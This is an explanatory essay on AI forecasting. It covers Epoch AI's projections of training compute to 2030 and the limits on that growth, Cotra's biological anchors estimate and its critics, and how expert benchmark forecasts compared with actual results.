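*AI in 2030* bases its main projection on a longer record. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010 and expects this growth to continue until 2030, when the largest training run would use about 10²⁹ operations. The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform that many. If the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 had continued, training runs would have reached this size in 2023.

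Epoch AI then asks whether developers could get the inputs that such a run requires.

| Input | Recent growth | On trend by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of a leading cluster | 1.9x a year | about $200 billion |
| Power for the largest run | 2.1x a year | about 10 gigawatts |
| Installed computing power of leading AI chips | 2.3x a year | enough for larger runs |
| Training text for language models | 2.7x a year | public human-written text may run out |

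A single cluster of this kind would cost close to 1% of American GDP. Epoch AI's case that this spending is feasible rests on revenue, which had been growing about 3x a year at the leading AI companies. At that rate, they would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030. Investors can also pay for a cluster before the revenue arrives if they expect it to, so the forecast depends partly on what investors will believe.

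Ten gigawatts is more than nearly any single power plant produces. Developers can split a run across several data centres, as Google did with an early Gemini model. They can also add solar panels with batteries or build off-grid gas generators. But Epoch AI concedes that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be too hard to organise by 2030.

Chip supply leaves room for training runs to grow faster than the world's installed AI computing power, but only for a few years. A frontier run in 2025 occupied about 2.5% of that total. If runs stop getting longer, and their compute grows 5x a year while the total grows 2.3x, a frontier run would occupy every AI chip in the world by about 2030. At 4x a year, this would happen around 2032. The trend could continue past those dates only if chip production sped up a great deal.

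Developers may also run out of public human-written text before 2030. The stock is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens. Images, video and audio might add ten times as much, although models have so far learned less of value from them. Developers can also have models generate data, especially where a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek, for example, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens for training its R1 model. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is uncertain whether such data can teach a model abilities it doesn't already partly have.

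Its argument for extending the trend is that growth has lasted more than fourteen years, that the spending plans of chipmakers and AI companies support the trend to 2028, and that no single obstacle clearly stops it before 2030. Even the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not disrupt the trend. The longer record deserves more trust than OpenAI's five-year record because it includes both the burst of 2017 and the pause that followed, so neither has much effect on the slope.

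Even if no single obstacle is likely to stop the growth of training compute, the trend may not continue, because several inputs must all keep up. If five inputs each had an independent 90% chance of keeping up, all five would do so only 59% of the time. The chances are not independent, since a company with enough money can overcome some shortages of power and chips. But growth then depends on money, which Epoch AI already calls the largest uncertainty. A war, a recession, strict regulation or a decision by laboratories to pause could also interrupt growth, while AI systems that automate research could push it above the trend.

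Epoch AI doesn't claim that its compute forecast can predict when AI will be able to do every cognitive task that a skilled person can do, because nobody knows how much compute this would take or whether it would need new methods. Estimates of the compute required based on the human brain or on evolution differ widely. Epoch AI's capabilities forecast covers only tasks on which models have already begun to improve, so Epoch AI treats it as a minimum.

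### Reasons to expect slower growth

Larger clusters take longer to build, and this alone could slow growth even if investors stay keen. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimate the time between planning a project and using the result.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
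| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to construction time. Investors don't know whether the next increase will be profitable. Committing the money for a thousandfold increase now would be ruinous if they overestimated the returns, so they are more likely to fund one step, see what the new models earn and then decide on the next. Longer construction delays each decision. Edelman and Ho start from OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2x a year. A simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they estimate around 2035.

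The numbers are rough. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though one to two years is typical, and Edelman and Ho accept that the added delay could be as little as four months for each tenfold increase. Their argument also applies more directly to a company's total compute than to its largest run, because a company can keep training compute growing at 5x for another year or two by giving one run a larger share of its chips.

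Companies don't always choose to increase training compute from one model to the next, as OpenAI showed in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models used roughly a hundred times as much compute as their predecessors. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had chosen a smaller model and focused on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining.

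OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because of a choice about where compute would help most, so the decrease is weak evidence that developers couldn't train larger models. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. But the decrease is a problem for forecasters who treat the newest model as the next point on the compute trend. A forecaster who knew only about the decrease could easily have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5.

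Spending had not slowed by late 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, an annual rate close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, chip performance per dollar also grows about 1.49x a year. If both trends hold, OpenAI's total compute is growing about 4.5x a year and Anthropic's about 6x. These totals include the compute used to serve customers, so they don't show how fast training runs are growing, but both rates are far above the 2.2x in Edelman and Ho's starting point.

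The supply of chips is growing much more slowly. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. Leading companies can outpace that for a while because they still use less than half of all AI compute, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds. If they used half of it, and their use grew 4x a year while the total grew 2.5x, they would be using all of it within eighteen months. To keep up that pace afterwards, the whole industry would have to expand faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

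Power has so far been closer to the projection. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, within the range that Edelman and Ho gave, and the largest sites are approaching one gigawatt. To get from one gigawatt at the end of 2026 to ten at the end of 2030, developers would need growth of about 1.8x a year, less than the past trend of 2.1x. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has computing power equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans a site equal to 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the largest site grows a little over 2x a year, so if training runs grow 5x a year, they will soon need several sites or a much larger share of each one.

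Money remains the most important limit. Epoch AI now estimates that the cost of training is growing 3.5x a year, faster than the 2.5x given in *AI in 2030*. Over five years, costs would grow about 500-fold at the newer rate, compared with about 100-fold at the older one. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at 1.49x a year, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years rather than the seventeen months it takes at 5x annual growth. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't keep up unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. It estimates that without that success, developers would need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining compute.

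Growth in training compute could slow to 3x a year and the projection for 2030 would still hold. Compute has to grow 200-fold from Grok 4's level to reach 10²⁹ operations, which would happen in late 2028 at 5x a year, in spring 2030 at 3x and in spring 2031 at 2.5x. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, two of the organization's researchers thought that growth had probably already fallen below 5x, and that it would be 2.5x to 3x without longer training runs. They still expected a run of 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade, which is only just compatible with those slower rates.

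It is getting harder to check which figures are right because developers now disclose little, and Epoch AI labels many of its estimates as low-precision. It estimated the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, from the model's benchmark scores. That may be the best available method, but a forecaster can't then use the estimate as evidence that compute predicts scores. A commenter on *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028, which is growth of nearly 4x a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use in total.

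### What a compute slowdown would do to task lengths

If compute growth slows, forecasts of what AI can do should slow as well, but by how much? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, answer this for the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. They assume that the horizon *Y* depends on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

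Here *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from better algorithms. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which take compute too:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, *λ* measures how much more progress they get from using more of it, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles within months at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, and that total grows at rate *g*, then

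growth rate of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025 both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, the horizon doubling about every seven months. In this model that is possible only if *γ* is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

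The result depends heavily on the model, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a fixed ratio. The data from those years can't show that compute caused the horizon to grow. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested whether the horizon rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, using different sizes of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within these families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had used their compute. But most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and gains seemed to level off for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call the results consistent with the theory but not decisive.

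Under OpenAI's own spending projection, as reported in the press, compute follows roughly its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. With that compute, the model projects a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend implies.

The delay is longer at 80% because models reach any given task length later at that standard, so more of the progress happens after compute slows. For example, if growth fell to a quarter of its old rate, each doubling would take 28 months instead of 7. A milestone two doublings away when the slowdown began would then come three and a half years late, and one four doublings away would come seven years late.

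The model explicitly excludes runaway software progress, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms so quickly that research speeds up without more chips. It assumes that only compute for experiments limits research, so a million automated researchers with no extra compute would not speed it up. If researchers' labour also matters, a slowdown in compute growth alone slows AI progress less, and if AI can supply that labour, the forecast could fail completely. Whitfill and colleagues say their results hold only until this feedback loop begins.

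Recent progress is also some evidence against a fixed ratio. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Epoch AI gives 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. It reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute. But the ECI doesn't measure the time horizon, so this doesn't refute the model.

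### Forecasting to 2040

On their podcast, Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, and Edelman extended the trends in straight lines for another ten years. They describe the result as the single most likely story, but accept that it is very unlikely to come true in detail.

Compute grows rapidly until about 2030, after which each tenfold increase takes longer. By about 2035, AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and the economy grows about 10% a year. Companies start mass-producing robots, and by 2038 there are hundreds of millions or more.

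The 2035 date comes from a very loose argument. The step from today's models to those of 2030 would be about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and full automation of cognitive work might then take another hundredfold increase in compute. One speaker gave a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. The other thought the median date could be a decade later than the most likely one, because there are more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. They said they couldn't estimate well how fast companies could build robots, how much faster science would go with far more researchers, or how much it would matter if those researchers were much more intelligent than people.

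"By 2040, we are at the point where my forecasting fails," one of the forecasters says, and the closing summary repeats that their models break down. By then, in their scenario, AI and robots would be doing most of the work of building chips, power plants and more robots. The growth rates of the 2010s and 2020s come from a period when people did that work and investors decided each year how much to pay for it.

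## Biological anchors: a 2020 forecast checked against what followed

To predict when advanced AI will arrive from a projection of compute, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute such AI would take to train. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the fullest attempt to estimate that amount in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She used the human brain, a human lifetime, the genome and the whole of evolution as reference points, then compared the resulting estimates with the compute she expected developers to be able to afford each year.

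Cotra uses "transformative AI" (TAI) to mean AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Later writers often treat her dates as forecasts of AGI, although AGI might not raise growth that much.

Her date for TAI is the first year in which

spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ compute needed with 2020 algorithms

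The left side is effective compute, with 2020 as its base year. The date makes sense only if a shortage of compute is what holds AI back. In its visual guide to the report, Epoch AI describes compute as the key bottleneck in Cotra's framework.

### How much compute would it take?

Cotra put most weight on three estimates for a neural network somewhat more powerful than the brain. They share one formula:

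training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience. Cotra assumed about 10¹⁵ for the human brain and 10¹⁶ for the model, expecting human designs to be less efficient. *P* is the number of parameters. The fairly steady ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks gave about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the connections between cells in a human brain. *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of training examples needed. With *α* at about 0.8, this number grows almost in proportion to *P*.

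Cotra was least sure of *H*, the effective horizon length. This is roughly how long the model has to act before it gets feedback to learn from, and it differs from the time horizon of a finished model. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second. A model that has to learn how to master unfamiliar jobs might need months or years of experience for each example. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, so she divided the range into short, medium and long horizons. In the medium range, a typical example lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. With 10¹⁴ examples, the total is

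10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ operations

Real training would mix short and long examples, and the average length depends heavily on the mix. Suppose a share *q* of the data teaches one-second skills, the same share of what remains teaches ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. Cotra calculated that the average length is about 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2. The second mix takes about 150,000 times as much compute, and nobody in 2020 knew which mix was more realistic.

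Her other three estimates use different reference points:

- **Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so the model has 750 million parameters, but each example lasts between 1 and 32 years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, and by the same reasoning some $2 million should have been enough to train a model that picks up new video games as a person does. Nobody had one.
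- **Lifetime.** A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years) performs 10²⁴. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models learn so much more slowly than people. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes of reading, and DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the game StarCraft, on ten thousand lifetimes of experience.
- **Evolution.** Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ were alive at once. If each performed 10⁴ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹.

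| Estimate | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The medians span 14 orders of magnitude. Cotra then reduced the probability of the lowest values, because a company would probably have built TAI already if it took so little compute. She ruled out anything below 10²³ operations, about what AlphaStar used, and partly discounted values up to 10²⁷. This raised the lifetime anchor's median to about 10²⁸.

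The weights are Cotra's personal judgments. She thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but could see how someone might say a third. Her central date depends less on the extremes than it might appear from the table, because the middle of the distribution falls near the medium-horizon estimate. The three smaller estimates have a combined weight of 35%, and so do the three rows below medium horizon in the table.

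According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecast gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Other accounts put the median at 2050 or 2053. The 2100 figure is well below 100% partly because Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if it needed more compute than evolution had used.

### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra's median had moved to 2040 by 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model moved the original date from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating the compute needed but divided AI research into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over. Effective compute then grows faster well before AI can do all the work. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that this feedback had barely begun, so leaving it out can't explain why progress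 from 2020 to 2025 outran Cotra's forecast.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) reports on a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong records differed substantially from Cotra on her inputs for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency.

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander also applies most of the results to Cotra's report.

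| Input | Epoch AI's figure, growth per year | Cotra and Davidson's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | part of compute | close |
| Operations per dollar | part of compute | close |
| Length of training runs | part of compute | left out |
| Compute (product of the three above) | 3.6x | – |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.0x | about 1.3x |
| Effective compute | 10.7x | too low |

The 2020 forecast got spending and hardware prices nearly right, which was impressive because it meant anticipating the rush to build giant data centres. Alexander attributes its late date mainly to a low figure for algorithmic progress. If compute grows 3.6x a year, effective compute grows 4.7x a year with Cotra's figure for algorithms and 10.8x with Epoch AI's. A gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in about 15 years at the lower rate and about 10 years at the higher one.

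But a five-year error is too small to explain a median around 2050. GPT-3 used roughly 10²³ operations, about 11.5 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon estimate. With compute growing 3.6x a year, that gap would close by 2037 even at Cotra's low figure for algorithmic progress. In Davidson's original model, effective compute grew only about 2.5x a year, which leaves about 1.9x for compute after dividing out 1.3x for algorithms. The table shows the effect of changing either rate.

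| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 1.3x | 2049 |
| 1.9x | 3x | 2035 |
| 3.6x | 1.3x | 2037 |
| 3.6x | 3x | 2031 |

Correcting either rate alone removes more than a decade. The missing growth in run length, about 1.4x a year, could explain about half the difference between 1.9x and 3.6x. Small errors in spending and hardware prices, multiplied together, could explain the rest.

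The four dates also assume that growth stays constant until the gap closes. Chip supply and budgets may not support 3.6x growth for long after 2030, so 2.5x could still be closer than 10.8x to the actual average over thirty years. Crox could check only the first five years.

### An image-recognition test as a stand-in

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one only until it matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. On the fitted trend, the compute needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency improved about 1.7x a year.

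Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with compute needs halving every two to three years. She reasoned that many researchers had worked directly on image recognition, with a clear score to improve. Nobody could work on TAI that way, so progress would have to come indirectly from work on other problems. TAI might also need advances in vision, language and movement together. An older study of six fields found halving times of 13 to 36 months, which seemed to support some caution.

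If Cotra had used 1.7x unchanged, the gap of ten orders of magnitude would close in about 13 years instead of 15. So her adjustment accounts for about two of the five years of error, and the choice of test for the other three.

The test misled her because progress on an easy task is a poor guide to progress on a hard one. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy ways to match a 2012 image classifier with less compute, while frontier models could still improve a lot. Small training runs can also fail to show improvements that help mainly at large scale.

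DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, illustrates such improvements. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more powerful chips. Epoch AI notes that the most effective of DeepSeek's methods work best at scale. This complicates Cotra's formula, which multiplies compute by algorithmic gain as if they were independent. If developers stop building larger models, they may also find fewer of the improvements that larger models make possible.

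### How fast algorithms improve now

Even the corrected figure of 3x a year is uncertain. Epoch AI researchers derived it from language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law like Chinchilla's, in which better algorithms multiply the effective parameters and data by a constant factor each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. If compute grows 3.6x a year, a gap of ten orders of magnitude would close in about 12 years at the slowest rate in that range and 8 years at the fastest.

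The interval may also be too narrow, because researchers can't observe the quality of an algorithm directly. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, a statistical fit will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. If companies with less compute have better methods, because they have to use it efficiently, the fit will overestimate algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is higher than those of earlier studies but broadly consistent with them.

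Cotra also distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make a previously impossible training run feasible. None of these studies can give a yearly rate for breakthroughs that haven't happened.

### Do brains tell us anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that we can't infer the resources one needs from those the other uses. He thought that whoever builds AGI will probably use methods nobody knew in 2020, and that those methods could need far less compute than any of Cotra's estimates. He also argued that averaging several estimates doesn't help if none of them is connected to the answer.

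Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions about how people would develop TAI that Cotra had explicitly not made. He also argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the estimates are useful as limits on the date even if they can't identify it. Evolution produced human intelligence, so it is reasonable to doubt that engineers would need vastly more computation than it used.

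How much such limits narrow the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. At 2.5x a year, crossing the 14 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution estimates takes 35 years. At 10.8x a year, it takes less than 14. If growth stayed that fast, even a huge error about the compute needed would move the date by only a few years. If growth slowed after 2030, the same error would move the date much further.

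Events since 2020 give each side some support. Alexander points out that, as Cotra expected, AI has improved mainly through more compute, and better methods have multiplied its effect. But the reasoning models of late 2024 used compute in ways that the earlier pretraining scaling laws did not cover, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

A later objection concerns Cotra's step from the brain to a machine. She estimated how much worse human designs are than natural ones by comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, noticed that most of these comparisons have little to do with AI algorithms in 2020 and would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But if algorithms improve 3x a year, those of 2040 will need about 3.5 billion times less compute than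 those of 2020, so one adjustment can't be right for both years. This is a serious problem because Cotra's calculation of future progress starts from what algorithms could do in 2020.

### The case for first principles

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, defends this kind of reasoning because the alternative, extrapolation, has often failed. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he grants that extrapolation is often better for predicting progress on tasks that AI can already do a little, but he thinks estimates based on the brain's resources are more useful for tasks that AI can't do at all.

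His main example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, listing what AI could and couldn't do. It omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025. A forecaster who extended the abilities in Ng's table would have predicted better versions of the same tools and missed most of the abilities that became important.

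Erdil sees the same mistake in an influential 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect. He assumed companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that work, with an average cost saving of about 15%. Multiplying the three gives about 0.7%. All three numbers are based on the AI of the time, so the result leaves out anything later systems learn to do.

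To replace such estimates, Erdil lists what should be enough to match the brain on a cognitive task:

- about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run the model
- about 10²⁴ operations to train it
- as much data as a person sees in a lifetime
- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, which a search as large as evolution's could find using far less than 10⁴⁵ operations

Developers already have the first three for most tasks, so Erdil concludes that they are missing the algorithm. He spreads the probability of finding it evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the compute that developers have used so far and 10⁴⁵ operations. He puts the total so far at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ and expects it to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. That would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of up to 20%. He halves this in case the model is wrong and gets a 10% chance of human-level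 AI by 2030. He then argues that the chance should be higher, because developers can use extra training compute to make up for a worse algorithm.

The even spread is an assumption, like the choice of prior for a break in a trend. Replacing 10⁴⁵ with Cotra's 10⁴¹, for example, would raise the 20% to 27%. The calculation also uses a compute trend to project the 2030 total from today's, so it still relies on some extrapolation.

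Ng's table is good evidence that lists of current abilities are a poor guide to the next decade. It is weaker evidence for brain comparisons, since nobody could have used one in 2016 to predict that programming would come before household robots. Erdil also cites Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 combined an estimate of the brain's speed with Moore's law and predicted human-level AI in 2029, a date many forecasters now take seriously. Kurzweil's calculation covered the compute needed to run such an AI but left out the much larger amount needed to train it, so his date could turn out to be right even though his reasoning was flawed.

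### Testing the anchors from below

It is too early to say that Cotra's median was wrong. Alexander calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, which mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Even if TAI arrived in 2031, that would be consistent with Cotra's forecast, which gave it a 10% chance by then.

The estimates of the compute needed are harder to test than the growth rates. Cotra noted that her framework implied 2020's AI models should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with the evidence, but it is hard to think of a result that would clearly have contradicted it.

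Developers can show that an estimate is too low by training a model with more compute than it specifies and not producing TAI. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025. If algorithms improved 3x a year from 2020, that equals about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, which is ten times the lifetime estimate even after Cotra raised it to 10²⁸. The world economy isn't growing at anything like 30% a year, so the lifetime estimate now looks too low. If algorithms improved only 1.3x a year, Grok 4's total is about 2 × 10²⁷, which is below the lifetime estimate and so doesn't test it. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore makes it harder to judge the anchors as well as the date.

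If effective compute grew 10.8x a year from Grok 4, it would reach the next estimate, the short-horizon one of 10³¹, in 2027 and the medium-horizon estimate around the end of 2030. Because each estimate is a wide distribution, passing its median without TAI would make the estimate less likely but wouldn't refute it. If TAI did arrive near one of these medians, the match could be a coincidence, since it would be a single result.

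## Benchmark scores: forecasts compared with results

Forecasts of benchmark scores can often be checked within a year, while it may take decades to find out whether Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI were right. Since 2021, several groups have collected benchmark forecasts from AI researchers and professional forecasters and compared them with the results.

### The MATH benchmark and the mathematics olympiad

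In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years. One was MATH, a collection of competition problems that his group had published. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. As Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*, the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly soon to Steinhardt.

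The forecasts were overconfident as well as too low, because the result was far out in the tail of the forecasters' probability distribution. The contest's website limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may explain some of the overconfidence. But Steinhardt had also paid a group with a strong record to forecast the 2026 score, using software that had no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

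The timing made the miss look worse. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Benchmark records rise in steps, each time someone publishes a better model, so the accuracy of a forecast for a fixed date can depend heavily on whether a model comes out a few days earlier or later.

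Forecasts were also too low for MMLU, the exam questions on which Chinchilla had beaten Gopher. Forecasters expected a score of 57%, and the actual score was about 68%. On a fourth benchmark, which measures whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, progress was slower than they expected.

The next year's forecasts of the MATH score were slightly too high. The June 2023 result was 69.6%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a little below his own median forecast. Metaculus, a crowd-forecasting site, shows a median of 76.3% for its question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*.

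The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered longer periods. Its 169 forecasters, who had also disagreed with Cotra's inputs, were domain experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of forecasting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on each of the four AI benchmarks.

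| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' forecasts imply that the chance of all four outcomes was at most 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that assumes the outcomes were independent, and one general improvement in language models could produce all of them. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see the forecasting errors of 2022 to 2026 in this way, as one large correlated miss that may not happen again. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, which is to start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, works badly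 for AI.

The tournament gives some support to plain trend extrapolation. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the median of all their forecasts did not clearly beat it. Many questions were easy for the algorithm, though, because they concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

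### A standing panel of experts

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of experts every month. The panel has 339 members from universities, AI companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, each person gives a median and a range. The median expert expected that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and that AI would use 7% of the country's electricity.

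One question concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Models solved less than 2% of them when Epoch AI introduced it. The median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Fewer than a quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the best score in September 2026 as 94%. Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems by then, so the test may not be quite the same, but the corrections can hardly explain why models passed the median forecasts four years early.

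In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

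That example is weaker than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, a score of 33% with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025 rather than 33%, a difference of three problems.

The panel also expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a value of 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post from Planned Obsolescence, reviews a forecaster's predictions from mid-January 2026 and finds that the one about software tasks already looked too low by early March.

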